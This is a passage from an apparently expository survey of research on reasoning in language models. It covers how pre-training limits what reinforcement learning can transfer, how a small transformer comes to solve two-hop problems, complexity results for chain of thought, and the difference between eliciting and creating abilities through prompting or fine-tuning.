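Controlled experiments can test this more directly, because the researchers know all of the model's training data. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pre-trained models of 100 million parameters only on generated arithmetic stories. The same chain of calculations can appear in different settings, such as a zoo or a school. In one experiment, pre-training covered long problems in one setting and only two-step problems in another.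 Reinforcement learning then used problems of every length from both settings.

The result depended on how much of the second setting the model had seen in pre-training. With none, or with 0.1% of the data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill. With 1%, the model learned to solve problems of up to 20 operations in the second setting. The model apparently has to learn the basic steps in pre-training, but a small number of examples is enough. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) similarly argues that reinforcement learning in large models may be limited by the reasoning foundations laid earlier.

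A model trained on worked solutions may learn, in part, a habit of working things out. Cao and colleagues took their training solutions from two larger models, Qwen3-30B, which solved 82% of the deduction puzzles, and Llama 3.3, which solved 33%. They kept the wrong solutions. On the puzzles, the student models learned more from Qwen's solutions. On the realistic tasks, both students got their best average scores after training on Llama's solutions, although most of Llama's puzzle answers were wrong.

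### A transformer that suddenly stops guessing

Models don't always improve gradually with training. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a three-layer transformer on two-hop problems with distractors. Each input contains five separate chains, such as "Ada is Ben's mother" and "Ben is Cleo's father", with symbols in place of the names. The model has to identify the person at the end of Ada's chain.

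Over about the first 400 training steps, the transformer learned to tell which names end a chain and chose each of the five about equally often. At around 800 steps, it abruptly became almost perfect. Guo and colleagues worked out what each layer does after the change.

1. The first layer stores, next to each name, the name that came before it. "Ben" now carries a note saying "Ada", and "Cleo" carries one saying "Ben".

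2. The second layer starts from the question, "Ada", and finds the name whose note says "Ada". That is Ben.

3. The third layer finds the name whose note says "Ben", which is Cleo.

The change is sudden because each lookup depends on the ones before it. Guo and colleagues reduced the procedure to three adjustable numbers, one per layer. A layer's attention to the right name is *e*ᵘ/(*e*ᵘ + *M*), where *M* is the number of competing names and *u* is that layer's number multiplied by the strength of the earlier lookups. Suppose the second layer's number is 5 and there are 46 competitors. If the first lookup works at a tenth of full strength, *u* is 0.5 and the right name gets 3% of the attention. At full strength, *u* is 5 and it gets 76%. Improving one layer therefore has almost no effect until the others work, and then all the layers improve together. The three-number model showed the same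 sudden drop in error, but without the period of guessing.

Large models may be stuck at the guessing stage on these problems. When the prompt held one distracting chain, the probability that Llama2-7B gave the right answer fell by half, and with more chains it was close to guessing. Guo and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 1,000 prompts, each with one distracting chain. Afterward it answered correctly, with high probability, on prompts with as many as five chains in total. This is a rare case of a small amount of training carrying over to harder problems. They think Llama switched to the same procedure as the small transformer. That is plausible, but the evidence for Llama is mostly its answers.

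### Written steps as extra computation

On the third explanation, the steps themselves supply the ability, because a transformer that has to answer at once can do only a limited number of operations in sequence. Each layer processes all parts of the input in parallel, and only the layers run one after another, so a 40-layer network can carry out at most about 40 operations that each need the result of the one before. This isn't the same as 40 hops, because a single layer can combine many pieces of information. After the model writes a token, it runs through all its layers again with that token as part of the input, so writing *T* tokens gives it *T* more passes.

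*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can, after *T* written steps, compute anything that a circuit of about *T* gates can. A circuit here is a network of simple gates such as "and", "or" and "not". Without written steps, the transformer can solve only problems that suit shallow circuits.

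One such class, TC⁰, contains the problems that circuits with majority-vote gates can solve without getting deeper as the input gets longer. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey what researchers have proved in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The table gives results for inputs of length *n* when the network stores each number in about log *n* bits.

| Number of written steps | What a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve |
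| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About *n* | At most what a computer solves in time proportional to *n*² |
| Any power of *n* | Exactly what a computer solves in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything a computer can solve |

A few written steps therefore add nothing in theory, and the gain comes when the number of steps grows with the problem. The results for *n* steps and for powers of *n* use a simplified form of attention. The whole comparison also assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, which most researchers believe but nobody had proved as of August 2026.

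Li and colleagues' experiments agree with the theory. A one-layer transformer could add up numbers and give the remainder after division, a task that can be done in parallel. In tasks such as repeatedly squaring a number, each step needs the previous result. On those tasks, transformers that answered directly either needed many layers or failed, while shallow ones succeeded by writing out the steps.

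Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) asked in *Let Me Think!* whether many short chains of thought can replace one long one. In their task, a model must say which of two points on a graph connects to a starting point, which is like deciding which of two conclusions follows from a fact when every rule has one condition. If the usual assumption about TC⁰ holds, one long chain solves the task, but a majority vote over short chains of fixed length does barely better than chance, even with a huge number of them.

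They get more precise numbers by assuming that each written step looks up the neighbours of one point. In one example, there are two separate paths of 20 links each, and the question is which far end is on the same path as the starting point. Nineteen lookups are always enough to answer. With nine or fewer, the chance of a right answer is exactly 50%, because no route explored from the start can have met a route explored from either end.

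In a second type of graph, a short path and a long path connect each junction to the next, and nothing marks which is which. Guessing at each junction gives a route about 1.5 times as long as the shortest one, on average. Mirtaheri and colleagues proved that a model whose chain has substantially fewer steps than that does barely better than guessing, even if the chain is long enough to write out the shortest route. A model needs enough steps to search for a proof as well as to state it. In their tests on this type of graph, both a small trained transformer and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model needed many more parallel attempts to make up for a slightly shorter chain.

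These limits apply as problems grow without bound, and they can't explain most of the failures in the cases. DeBERTa scored 99% at depth five of DELTA without writing out intermediate steps, and a 12-layer BERT with hand-set weights solves SimpleLogic to depth ten. The fine-tuned models that failed to combine two invented facts had far more than two layers. They more likely failed because of where and in what form the facts are stored.

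Written steps provide extra computation, but a model has to learn what to write. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) notes that its proofs about what a network could compute with written steps don't show that training will find the solution. That fits the small models of 2022, which did worse when they wrote out steps as prompted.

A model can also do the extra computation without writing text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes theoretical work showing that looped transformers, which reuse their layers, can match a chain of thought on any deterministic computation in the same number of rounds. If this explanation is right, the number of sequential operations is what matters, and writing out steps is one way to increase it.

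### Bringing out an ability or creating one

Eliciting an ability means getting a model to use something it has already learned, while creating one means changing the model so that it can do something new. Prompting is mostly limited to eliciting abilities, although a prompt can also supply new facts or demonstrate a procedure. Fine-tuning can do either, which makes its results harder to interpret.

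A failed prompt doesn't show that a model lacks the ability. With the same weights, GPT-4 scored 40% at depth five of DELTA without examples and 83% with nine examples. With 100 rules in RuleWorld, GPT-5.5 got 33% of three-hop questions right in logic notation and 90% in English. Results also depend on the checkpoint, since one version of OLMo3 could fail a multi-hop test that a slightly earlier or later version passed.

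Asking a model the same question many times can reveal an ability that one attempt misses. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹²⁸. That is 12% when *p* is 0.1%, 72% when *p* is 1% and over 99% when *p* is 5%. A model that fails a single attempt may therefore have a weak ability that better prompting or training could strengthen. Success must be defined strictly, because random guessing on a true-or-false question would almost always produce at least one correct answer. Zhang and colleagues counted an attempt as a success only if the answer and every step were correct.

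They used this measure to find out what reinforcement learning adds. They had pre-trained their models on problems of two to ten operations. On new problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised the score for a single attempt but not for 128 attempts, so it made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations raised both scores on problems longer than ten operations, including those of 15 to 20. The models could solve almost none of these longer problems before, so this looks like a new ability. Training worked best on problems just beyond the models' reach. Much of the disagreement over whether reinforcement learning creates reasoning may come from researchers testing on problems of different difficulty.

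Success after fine-tuning doesn't show that the model had the ability before. Vompa and Tammet's networks started from random weights and reached nearly 100% on SimpleLogic. So a model that scores 99% after fine-tuning on 100,000 examples may have had no such ability at the start.

The amount of training a model needs gives some indication of whether training strengthened an existing ability or taught a new one. Creswell and colleagues' model needed only 300 updates to draw conclusions reliably from the right sentences, but it still made errors in choosing those sentences after 40,000. It could probably already draw conclusions and had to learn to select the sentences. Llama2-7B's training on 1,000 prompts is harder to interpret, because it could have strengthened a partly learned procedure or taught a new one. Training an untrained network of the same design on the same 1,000 prompts would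 help to distinguish these possibilities.

Evaluators can use both methods to answer different questions. A prompted score is a lower limit on what the model can do, and it is more informative when the model is given several prompts, many attempts and room to write out its steps. A fine-tuned score shows what someone with a given amount of data and computing power could get from the model. This matters for open models, which users can train further, and especially for dangerous abilities, where wrongly concluding that a model lacks the ability is worse than wrongly concluding that it has it.

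Fine-tuning isn't a perfect check either. Wen and colleagues gave the same training to versions of OLMo3 saved at different points in pre-training. In one task, the training data gave only the distances and compass directions between an unnamed city and other cities, and the model had to name the city. Some versions did this much better than others, and scores rose and fell as pre-training went on. After identical training on maths, the version saved at 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 29.8% for the version saved at 4.9 trillion.
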